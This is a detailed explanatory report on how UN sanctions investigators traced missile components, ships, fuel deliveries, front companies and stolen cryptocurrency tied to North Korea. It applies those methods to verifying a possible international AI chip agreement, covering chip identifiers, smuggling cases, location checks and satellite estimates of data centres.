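Panels and private researchers examine captured weapons for foreign parts so that they can ask companies specific questions, such as who bought a part with a given serial number that was found in a missile. Companies find such a question harder to ignore than a request for their whole customer list.

### How a component trace works

A trace starts with a weapon that someone has captured, salvaged or intercepted. Investigators photograph each part and its markings, including those inside the casing, and note the date and place. They also record everyone who has held the part since it was recovered. Without this record, a supplier could plausibly claim that someone had planted the part.

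A part's brand name and model number identify its likely maker. A date code, often four digits for the year and week, shows when the maker produced the part, and a batch number may narrow down which distributors received it. A serial number is the most useful marking because it belongs to a single item, so the maker may be able to look up the customer.

Investigators then ask the manufacturer to whom it sold the part, ask that buyer where it went, and repeat this for each resale. The trace ends when a seller has kept no records, has closed down or does not answer.

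### The Unha-3 rocket

North Korea launched its Unha-3 rocket on 12 December 2012, and South Korea salvaged debris from it the same month. The North Korea panel identified 14 types of foreign-sourced part in the debris, according to its report, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014). The panel could name a manufacturer for each type, but only a few parts had readable serial numbers.

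The panel asked all six countries concerned for information. Four sent details, and Switzerland promised more when its own investigation was over. The United States had not replied when the panel reported, although roughly half the individual parts were American.

The panel listed about 60 parts, besides some cable, and traced the supply chain of five, all British pressure transmitters. A company registered in Taiwan had acquired them in 2006 and 2010. The panel described the company as already known for illicit exports to North Korea.

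Most of the other traces failed for ordinary reasons. The maker of two British temperature transmitters had sold them in 2011, but the panel could not establish their route to North Korea. A British resistor and some South Korean memory chips had too few identifying marks to trace. About 30 of the American parts were amplifiers, a common component with many uses and sellers. The pressure switches and a connector came from old Scud missiles, and the ball bearings may have dated from the 1980s, long before the sanctions.

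A shipment caught in transit gives investigators more evidence because it comes with paperwork. When South Korea seized a cargo of graphite cylinders for missiles in May 2012, the panel worked out that the real sender was a trading company in Dalian, China. It also found that the recipient shared contact details with other companies, some of them suspected fronts for a Syrian weapons research centre.

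### The missile in Kharkiv

On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined the remnants on 27 January and 1 February. They identified the missile as North Korean, probably a KN-23 or KN-24.

Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reported more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models in the missile. Most belonged to the navigation system. The markings pointed to 26 companies headquartered in eight jurisdictions. Companies incorporated in the United States accounted for 75 per cent of the components, European companies 16 per cent and Asian companies 9 per cent.

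Half the components had identifiable date codes, and more than three quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. From the newest code, the investigators concluded that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. North Korea and Russia therefore had at most ten months to build, transfer and fire it. The codes also showed that North Korea could not have taken the recent components from stocks it held before the Council imposed sanctions in 2006, although such stocks could account for the oldest Unha-3 parts.

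Date codes could not show who had sold the components to North Korea. Conflict Armament Research had not yet sent its trace requests when it published, and it warned that its findings might change once the companies replied. It also withheld the companies' names while it worked with them, whereas UN panels have often gained influence by naming companies. Withholding names makes sense at this stage of a trace, when investigators need the makers' sales records and have no evidence that the makers did anything wrong. Experts quoted in Arab News' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks* (2024) thought the parts could help uncover North Korea's suppliers.

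Three members of the North Korea panel inspected debris from the same missile and reported in April 2024 that it belonged to North Korea's Hwasong-11 series, which includes the KN-23 and KN-24. In June, Russia's UN ambassador dismissed their report as made to order and pointed out that the three came from the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan. Custody of evidence matters more in such disputes than in an ordinary criminal case, because the state supplying the evidence may have a stake in the finding. Ukraine was at war with Russia when it provided the Kharkiv debris, and South Korea, which salvaged the Unha-3, is North Korea's main adversary.

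### Why a foreign part seldom proves a violation by its maker

King's College London published the panel's findings on British parts under a headline saying that UK companies had contributed to North Korea's missile programme. The programme did use their parts, but every manufacturer the panel contacted said it had not sold such parts to North Korean buyers. The panel concluded that North Korea bought them over the counter or through intermediaries in third countries. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in denying direct sales, but the one successful trace, to a company in Taiwan, supports their account.

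The sale may also have been legal whoever the buyer was. Almost none of the Unha-3 parts met the specifications on the UN's lists of banned goods. The closest were the ball bearings, which met some but not all of the criteria for a listed item. In 2013 the Council added a catch-all provision that let states stop unlisted goods that might help the banned programmes, but as of February 2014 the panel knew of no state that had used it.

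A trace is therefore more useful against intermediaries than against makers. It can identify the first buyer who lied about the end user, and a committee can then add that buyer to its sanctions list or a government can prosecute. An AI agreement could avoid part of the legal problem by covering every class of chip above a stated performance level, including civilian models, but enforcers would still need to prove what each seller knew.

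### What identifies an AI chip

AI chips should be much easier to trace than amplifiers or resistors. Leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, few companies design them, and the makers give each one several identifiers.

| Identifier | Location | Who usually records it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and batch marks | Surface of the chip package | Chip designer and foundry | Many chips share them; cooling equipment covers them |
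| Module serial number | Label and memory of the circuit board holding the chip | Chip designer and server maker | Someone can move the label; reading the memory requires a working module |
| Server serial number | Label and built-in management computer | Server maker, distributor and data centre operator | The owner can change the chips inside |
| Network address | Network card | Server maker and operator | Software can disguise it |
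| Cryptographic key | Inside some recent chips | Chip designer, which keeps the matching public key | The chip must have power and be able to communicate |

The cryptographic key is the hardest to fake. It is a secret number that the maker builds into the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret number, so a smuggler can't pass the check by copying a label.

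Since these records are scattered among several companies, an AI agreement could require chip designers, server makers and distributors to enter them in one register and update it at each resale. A panel that found a smuggled server could then look up its last registered owner instead of writing to four companies in turn.

### Smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on chip smuggling comes from American prosecutors enforcing US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Their cases show how smugglers get past companies' checks, but they don't involve violations of any international agreement, because the controls are national rules that China has never accepted.

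In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what they were shipping and where, and received more than $50 million from China. In December 2025 the department announced charges against two other men in the investigation, alleging that one of them had the chips relabelled in US warehouses.

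The Wire China noted that the department announced the case on the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. Many of the smuggled chips were therefore a model that the US government had just decided to allow. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same awkwardness whenever they revised their list of controlled chips, and investigators would need to know which rules applied on the date of each sale.

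In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user. The department does not say that all of these servers reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025.

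If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy roughly the 10,000 chips needed for a month-long training run of 10^25 FLOP.

The alleged method of concealment is just as relevant to an AI panel. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the server maker's compliance staff, and later reused some of them for a US government inspection. If so, inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. They would have exposed the replicas by testing whether a random sample of the servers could sign a message. The defendants are presumed innocent, and no court has tested the evidence yet.

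Prosecutors brought another case that month against three people accused of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company. The defendants allegedly planned to send the chips to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's notice *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled in total. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of the range matters more than the median, because the low end would be a minor breach of the controls and the high end a serious failure. Similarly, the North Korea panel could not tell in 2014 whether banned trade was rising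 or falling, partly because states did not report every seizure and partly because better concealment may have reduced the number of seizures.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is. A computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

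distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's owner says the chip is in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland beyond it. This would hold even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would then be 1,500 km.

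A slow reply is much weaker evidence. Network congestion or an indirect cable route can add delay, so an honest owner's chip may appear farther away than it is. A smuggler can also add delay but cannot remove it, so he cannot make a distant chip seem close without stealing its key. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down where the chip could be.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond. An accuracy of 32 km is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, or one data centre from another in the same city.

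Nvidia already has a system of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips and combines data from servers with data on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company said on 30 November 2026 that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date.

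The requirement would make it harder for a known cloud company to resell its chips secretly, but would do less about a buyer who posed as an ordinary business and never installed the software.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. The bill allows several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

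The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia decided to impose location checks on some of its customers two weeks later, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe, at least for identifying which country a chip is in.

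A House committee's version from March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow and that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the server case supports the second objection. The defendants allegedly prepared the replicas before the inspectors arrived, which would have required some warning.

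In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the three measures. On 4 December the Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to publish and pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it.

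An international agreement could use the same technique, but a different institution would probably have to run it. China would be unlikely to accept location checks that an American company runs and the US government can audit. It might accept them if an international body operated landmarks in several countries and checked American and Chinese chips on the same terms.

### Why a smuggled chip is harder to find than a missile part

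North Korea lost control of the Unha-3 and the Kharkiv missile at launch, and the debris ended up with governments that wanted it examined. A smuggled AI chip stays in a guarded building for its whole working life. The model it helps to train can spread around the world but does not contain the chip's serial number. Investigators might recover a few chips from intercepted shipments, repair shops or second-hand dealers, but they could not count on a steady supply.

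An AI panel would therefore have to trace most chips forwards, starting with the makers' sales records and asking each registered owner to show that its chips were still where they should be. If an owner could not account for a chip, the panel would have a last known owner and a date, much as the North Korea panel traced the pressure transmitters to a company in Taiwan.

Forward tracing would miss any chip that never entered the register. North Korea had to buy parts abroad, but China and the United States both have companies that design AI chips. A government that wanted a secret stock could take chips from a domestic factory before anyone recorded them. A chip's location also would not reveal who was using it. Chinese companies already rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice that another measure before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict.

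There would also be many false alarms, because chips fail, owners scrap them, and military sites may keep theirs off the internet. If a register held 10 million chips and 1 per cent stopped responding for innocent reasons, the panel would have 100,000 missing chips to explain. The 10,000 needed for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP could easily go unnoticed among them. A small panel could not investigate every case, so it would have to look for patterns, such as a distributor whose customers' chips all stopped responding within a few weeks of delivery.

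## Satellite images and ship tracking

A panel needs permission to enter a port, but it can buy satellite images of the port and track the ships that call there by their radio signals. The North Korea panel relied heavily on both methods because the Council had restricted bulk cargoes such as coal and fuel, which mostly travel by sea.

### Two sources of data

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position and course by radio. An international safety convention requires it on larger ships, and many smaller vessels carry a version with a shorter range. Companies collect the signals and sell the records.

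AIS is meant to prevent collisions, so it relies on crews to be honest. A crew can switch it off, enter a false destination or transmit another ship's identification numbers. A ship keeps its IMO number for life, but its radio number changes when it changes flag.

Satellite images don't rely on a ship's crew, but bad weather can make them unusable. In its March report, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) said it had usable images of the coal terminal at Nampo, a major North Korean port, for only 27 out of 60 days in November and December 2019. It counted at least 16 cargo ships at the docks on those 27 days and judged that the true number for the two months was higher.

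### Identifying a silent or disguised ship

A gap in a ship's AIS record proves little by itself, because equipment fails and crews can have honest reasons for silence. Investigators check whether the ship had time to do something it wanted to hide, and look for other evidence that it did. In April 2020 the North Korean ship *Jin Hung 9* sent no signal for nine days, although it needed only about two days to sail between the positions it reported before and after the gap. It also reported floating higher in the water, which suggests that it had unloaded. A satellite image from about 20 April, during the gap, showed it at anchor near the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan, close to a floating crane and a barge that appeared to hold coal. The UN Panel of Experts (2020) published this evidence in its mid-term report, along with China's reply that its own investigation was not finished.

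Finding a ship that has taken another's identity is harder. The tanker *New Konk*, which had delivered fuel to Nampo several times, last transmitted its own identification numbers in October 2019. In August 2020 a ship near Dongyin Island, in the East China Sea, transmitted a radio number that had once belonged to another tanker, the *Mouson 328*. Analysts measured the ship on a satellite image, and its dimensions closely matched those of the *New Konk*, which is 112 metres long and 18.5 metres wide. The *Mouson 328* is smaller, at 107.5 by 16.5 metres.

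In late 2019 someone registered the real *Mouson 328* as a newly built ship, the *Cherry 19*. Maritime authorities withdrew its new IMO number when they found that the application was fraudulent, but in October 2020 it reportedly joined Thailand's register as the *Smooth Sea 29*, using the *Cherry 19*'s papers. The *New Konk* could therefore use the *Mouson 328*'s identity without the obvious anomaly of two ships transmitting it at once. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reconstructed the swap from AIS records, images and registry documents.

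Photographs taken close to a ship can reveal more than a satellite image. The *New Regent*, a tanker on the UN sanctions list, posed as the *Hang Yu 11* when it tried to obtain fuel from a South Korean ship, but photographs showed the raised outline of the *New Regent*'s IMO number under the paint. Company registers can also reveal links between ships. The owners of the *New Konk* and of another tanker that supplied Nampo, the *Vifine*, gave the same address, and one company had owned both ships until May 2019. But several companies that owned such tankers dissolved within a year or two of registering, so the panel had nobody to question.

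Investigators can also use tracking data to check a government's denial. China told the panel that the bulk carrier *Lao Chuan Zhang 717* had not been near the port of Caofeidian in September 2019 and had kept its AIS on. The panel then found an AIS record showing the ship at Caofeidian on 8 September. China had a better argument about some smaller vessels that allegedly carried North Korean coal to the port of Qisha. It said that most bulk cargo ships look alike, so satellite images alone could not show that the vessels in port were the ones that had loaded coal at sea (UN Panel of Experts, 2019).

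Other governments could not easily check all of this evidence. Many of the images came from states the panel did not name, and the panel relied on commercial companies for tracking data. One of them, Windward, advertises in *What's new in the world of sanctions and the DPRK?* that it supported more than 20 cases in a single panel report.

### Estimating fuel imports

In resolution 2397, adopted in 2017, the Council banned sales of refined petroleum to North Korea except for 500,000 barrels a year, which suppliers must report to the committee. The United States and other governments estimated the unreported deliveries, and the panel passed on their figures. They counted the tankers that delivered fuel and multiplied by each one's capacity. Since an image of a tanker does not show how full it is, they repeated the calculation for several assumed levels of fill:

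volume = number of deliveries × average capacity × fill

For January to May 2020, 43 states counted 56 deliveries. Their totals imply an average capacity of about 32,200 barrels.

| Assumed fill | Calculation | Barrels | Share of the annual cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 56 × 32,200 × 0.33 | 595,000 | 119% |
| 50% | 56 × 32,200 × 0.50 | 902,000 | 180% |
| 90% | 56 × 32,200 × 0.90 | 1,623,000 | 325% |

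The lowest assumption, about a third, was the smallest cargo that the United States thought likely to make a voyage worthwhile.

The 56 tankers could carry 1.8 million barrels in total, so they would have reached the cap if they were 28 per cent full on average. The deliveries that Russia and China reported also count towards the cap, and including them lowers the average needed to about 22 per cent, which is not far below a third.

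By the end of September, the estimate that North Korea had exceeded the cap depended much less on how full the tankers were. One state had counted at least 121 deliveries since January. These came to more than three times the cap if the tankers were a third full, nearly five times if they were half full and more than eight times if they were 90 per cent full. North Korea could have stayed within the cap only if the tankers had been about 10 per cent full on average.

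The result for 2021 was much less clear, because North Korea had restricted trade to keep out Covid-19. Ten states reported 18 deliveries, which would have come to 323,000 barrels even if the tankers were 90 per cent full, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. Only by including ships still waiting to unload did the total reach 526,000 barrels, which was above the cap. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an article on the panel's last report, nevertheless said that North Korea had probably broken the cap for six years running, which would have to include 2021.

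Imports then recovered. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023) reported that 52 countries had identified 45 deliveries between January and August 2022, and that the panel put the total at nearly 800,000 barrels. For 2023, 55 states counted at least 87 deliveries by mid-September, totalling up to 1.5 million barrels, according to NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024).

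### The Russian and Chinese objections

China and Russia disputed the 43 states' report in messages to the committee on 27 July 2020. China said the states did not know how much fuel any shipment contained and had provided images of only a small portion of the 56 deliveries. It called a conclusion based on such estimates "neither scientific nor prudent". Russia said the report lacked objective and verifiable information. Both also objected that the states had converted Russia and China's reported deliveries from tons into barrels, although the committee had not agreed on a conversion rate.

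The United States replied that the images were good enough and numerous enough to demonstrate a breach, and that China and Russia had offered no other way to account for the imports. It attached documents to show that Chinese and Russian energy companies used the proposed conversion rate themselves.

The dispute over conversion made little difference to the result. Russia and China had reported 13,295 tons, and a ton of refined fuel contains between 6.4 and 8.4 barrels, depending on the product. The choice of conversion rate could therefore change the total by at most 27,000 barrels, about 5 per cent of the cap. The committee agreed on conversion formulas in January 2021.

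China was right that nobody knew the size of each cargo, but the states only had to show that the total exceeded the cap. Its complaint about the missing images was stronger, because a government that had seen pictures of only some deliveries had to trust the count of the rest.

Russia also argued that its exports were lawful until the committee announced that deliveries had reached 95 per cent of the cap. Resolution 2397 requires the committee to notify all states at that point, and suppliers must then stop deliveries. Since the committee decides by consensus, Russia and China could block the notice.

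The parties to an AI agreement could decide in advance how to convert different AI chips into a common unit and what share of a chip's maximum speed to assume. A state that thought an assumption unfair could supply its own records to replace it. The agreement could also make a limit apply automatically, without a vote to confirm that someone had reached it.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity

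Large data centres are easier to find than disguised tankers because they stay in one place and take many months to build. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest ones, based on satellite images and building permits. TechSpot reports that it also uses land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

The most useful objects in the images are often the cooling units outside the buildings. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of heat the units can remove indicates how much power the computers can draw. Dividing that figure by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips the site could run.

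Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this approach to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. It combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. The site has an estimated 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, puts that capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

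These estimates depend heavily on which chips are inside. Epoch AI believes Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and its figures imply that these chips need 2.1 kilowatts to match the computing power of one H100. If the buildings instead held H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, the same 170 megawatts would run about 121,000 of them, providing 50% more computing power. Satellite images would not reveal the difference, and cooling units do not show whether the owner has installed all the chips yet.

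The database's coverage is also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI chips delivered worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. It has since added others, including Horinger, but an AI panel would also need to know about smaller sites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on this database, recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Images would be especially useful for checking permits and company statements, which can be incomplete or misleading. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not an independent test of the project's accuracy.

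### What images and ship records miss

An image can show that a site has enough capacity for a large training run, but not whether one has taken place. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Horinger's equivalent of 81,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days. The site would look much the same from above if it spent the whole year answering users' questions. Capacity estimates are more conclusive for small sites. A building with room for only 100 H100s would need about eight years for the same run, so a panel could safely give it low priority unless its owner might be linking it to other sites.

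The fuel rules suggest a partial solution. The North Korea panel considered any unreported delivery a violation, whatever its size, although two of its experts thought this read too much into the resolution. An AI agreement could require governments to declare every data centre above a certain size, such as 10 megawatts, and state explicitly that an undeclared site is a violation whatever it is computing. Satellite images could then provide much of the evidence.

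Ship tracking would be far less useful for following chips than for following fuel, because chips are light enough to send by air. The 500,000 barrels of fuel that North Korea may import each year weigh roughly 62,500 tonnes. In eight-chip servers of 130 kilograms each, 10,000 H100s weigh about 163 tonnes, which two large cargo aircraft could carry. Smugglers can also divide them among many ordinary air freight shipments. Aircraft broadcast their positions much as ships do, but flight records don't show what the cargo is, so a panel would learn more from customs and sales records.

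A government could also hide a data centre inside another industrial site. Ten thousand chips need about 14 megawatts, while a large aluminium smelter can use more than 500, so the chips would raise the smelter's electricity use by less than 3 per cent. The chips' cooling units might not stand out among the smelter's other equipment. A panel would probably need a tip from someone who worked there, or a record of the chips' delivery, to find the data centre.

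## Following money through front companies and stolen cryptocurrency

Anyone hiding a data centre still has to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity, and those payments leave records with banks and suppliers. The North Korea panel used such records to identify who was behind banned trade, and its later reports also covered cryptocurrency theft.

### How investigators connect companies

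A front company usually has to register somewhere, which gives investigators names, addresses and dates to compare with other companies' records. In its February 2017 report to the UN Security Council, the panel described the *Jie Shun*, a ship caught carrying North Korean ammunition. A fax number shared with another shipping company linked the ship's operator to a wider group of firms and ships trading with North Korea.

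A shared address in an offshore centre is weaker evidence of a link between companies than a shared director, because one agent may register thousands of companies at its own office. DCB Finance, registered in the British Virgin Islands, had the same address as four front companies that moved money for a North Korean bank. It also shared several officers with a different North Korean bank, Daedong Credit Bank, which is much stronger evidence of who controlled it.

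Investigators also benefit from mistakes. Daedong's representative in the Chinese city of Dalian posed as a South Korean to register a company in Hong Kong, but entered his North Korean passport number on the form. In another case, a state opened a misrouted package from the Bank of East Land, which was on the UN sanctions list, and found a greeting card from the president of "Haedong Bank". The panel began investigating whether the two were the same bank. Defectors and former employees can sometimes explain such aliases, though their knowledge goes out of date.

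Bank records show who paid whom, when and how much. Two banks that hold no accounts with each other can pay through a third, a correspondent bank, where both have accounts. Dollar payments between Asian companies often pass through correspondents in New York, so an American bank may hold the payment record for a sale between companies in Hong Kong and Singapore. The US government can demand that record, but a panel cannot. The record names the front company rather than its owner, so investigators still need a registry entry or an invoice to identify the owner.

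### The Glocom radios

In July 2016, a state the panel did not name intercepted an air shipment from China to a company in Eritrea. The panel inspected the 45 boxes and found military radios, antennas and camouflaged rucksacks. Some of the boxes and equipment had "Glocom" labels, and a company of that name advertised almost all the items on its website. The manufacturer had stiffened the rucksacks with North Korean cigarette packaging.

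The air waybill, the shipping document for air freight, named a Beijing trading company as the sender. China's business registry identified the company's main shareholder. Commercial databases listed him as a director of another Beijing company, which had sent an earlier suspect cargo to Eritrea. China told the panel that it had searched its cargo and customs records for June and July 2016 and found no matching shipment from the mainland.

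Glocom said it was based in Malaysia and operated in more than ten countries, but it was not registered and had no presence at its listed address. Two Malaysian companies acted for it. One was the contact on its website, and the other, International Global Systems, had registered the website. The News International's *North Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, U.N. says* reports that this registration was public and dated from 2009.

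The panel linked Glocom to North Korea because an invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers carried the address of a Pyongyang company, Pan Systems Pyongyang. Glocom's stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", and someone had blurred the Korean characters in its catalogue.

Pan Systems Pyongyang began as the unofficial office of a Singaporean company. That company's director told the panel that he had known nothing of Pan Systems Pyongyang's activities for ten years, but the panel found that its head, Ryang Su Nyo, had visited Singapore eight times between 2010 and 2016 and met him there. He said her trips were for medical reasons. She also stopped in Malaysia to meet Glocom's representatives, according to Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia's shadow* (2025).

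The panel then traced the network's finances. Ryang had opened accounts at Daedong Credit Bank in the names of Pan Systems and International Global Systems. The network used these accounts to pay more than 20 companies, mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, for electronics, radio parts and transport. Companies registered in Hong Kong made some of Glocom's payments, which cleared through correspondent banks in New York. Pan Systems Pyongyang also received money from two North Korean companies on the UN sanctions list.

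Few of the payments to suppliers would have looked suspicious. Glocom sold one radio for about $8,000, but the five electronic cards in it cost about $15 in total. Many suppliers sold widely available products, and a bank had no reason to query the payments unless it knew who the buyer was.

The panel concluded that the shipment had broken the arms embargo and that Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang. It published documents to support both conclusions. It also said that North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, ran Pan Systems Pyongyang, but for that claim it cited only information it had obtained, which other governments could not check.

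Glocom's website closed shortly after the panel wrote to the Malaysian companies. Sending a letter of inquiry alerts the recipient, so investigators should copy websites and registry entries first. Malaysia had not replied when the panel published its report, but local media soon said that Malaysian police had taken pre-emptive action, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malaysia's front office role enabling North Korean WMD procurement*.

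Glocom survived the exposure. NK Pro's *North Korean soldiers spotted with sanctioned firm’s tech for first time* later reported that North Korea's army appeared to be using Glocom's equipment. Eight years after the panel's report, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, were still recommending that governments dismantle the Pan Systems network.

### A map made from panel reports

The RAND recommendation comes from Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025), in *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*. They used 12 years of panel reports and other sources to map the people, organisations, ships and aircraft that helped North Korea evade sanctions. They then calculated which of these, if stopped, would have disrupted the network most, and compared the results with the actual sanctions lists.

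Governments had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport, and nearly two-fifths of the best targets among entities that earned revenue. Mallory and colleagues estimated that authorities may have needed to sanction about 100 more entities.

The map has the same gaps as the reports it draws on. It can't include an investigation that a panel member blocked from publication, and a company may look central only because the panel studied it closely. But outsiders couldn't have tested the sanctions against the evidence if the panel hadn't published so much detail. An AI panel could make such checks easier by releasing its findings as a database as well as a report.

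### Following cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Each entry gives the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, which are strings of characters with no names attached.

After a theft, investigators start from the victim's addresses and follow each transfer outwards. They look for signs that one person controls several addresses, such as money from different thefts arriving in the same place. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police can ask who owns the account. Investigators have a complete record of payments from the start, which the panel never had for Glocom, but they may not know the name of anyone involved.

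Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to trace when a thief swaps it for another currency on a different blockchain, because investigators have to match entries on two ledgers by time and amount. It is also harder to trace after it passes through a mixer, a service that pools many users' money before paying it out. A very large theft is still hard to hide in a small pool. Suppose 100 equal deposits enter a mixer and 100 equal withdrawals leave. From the ledger alone, any withdrawal has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a particular deposit. But if 80 of the deposits were stolen money, an exchange that refused all 100 withdrawals would be wrong about only 20 of them.

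Once a broker has exchanged the cryptocurrency for cash or a bank transfer, the ledger does not show where the money goes or what it buys. Investigators then have to return to company registries and bank records.

Speed also matters. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of it left within about 20 minutes, across ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Nearly $2.7 billion was in freezable assets, mainly stablecoins, which are company-issued tokens tied to the value of a currency. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. If they could convert it all and find a seller, that would buy 48,000 AI chips at $50,000 each.

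### How much North Korea has stolen

The panel's last reports covered 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies. Later official figures come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven states formed in 2024 to report from outside the UN. Two American companies that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, publish their own counts. TRM attributed about 66 per cent of worldwide losses from cryptocurrency theft in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*.

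| Period | Amount stolen | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2023 | About $3 billion | North Korea panel |
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | MSMT |
| January to September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | MSMT |
| All of 2025 | About $2 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs, reported by RYT9 |
| January to 30 October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The counts do not match exactly. TRM's total since 2017 is $12.8 billion, which leaves $5.4 billion for the years before 2026, but the panel's and MSMT's figures add up to $5.85 billion by September 2025. The difference may come from disagreement about which thefts to attribute to North Korea or how to value the stolen currency.

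A few thefts also dominate the totals. The $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 made up about nine-tenths of the MSMT's figure for that year. Binance accounts for most of the 2026 total. Roughly $400 million of the rest was stolen between July and October, and Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported one large suspected theft in September.

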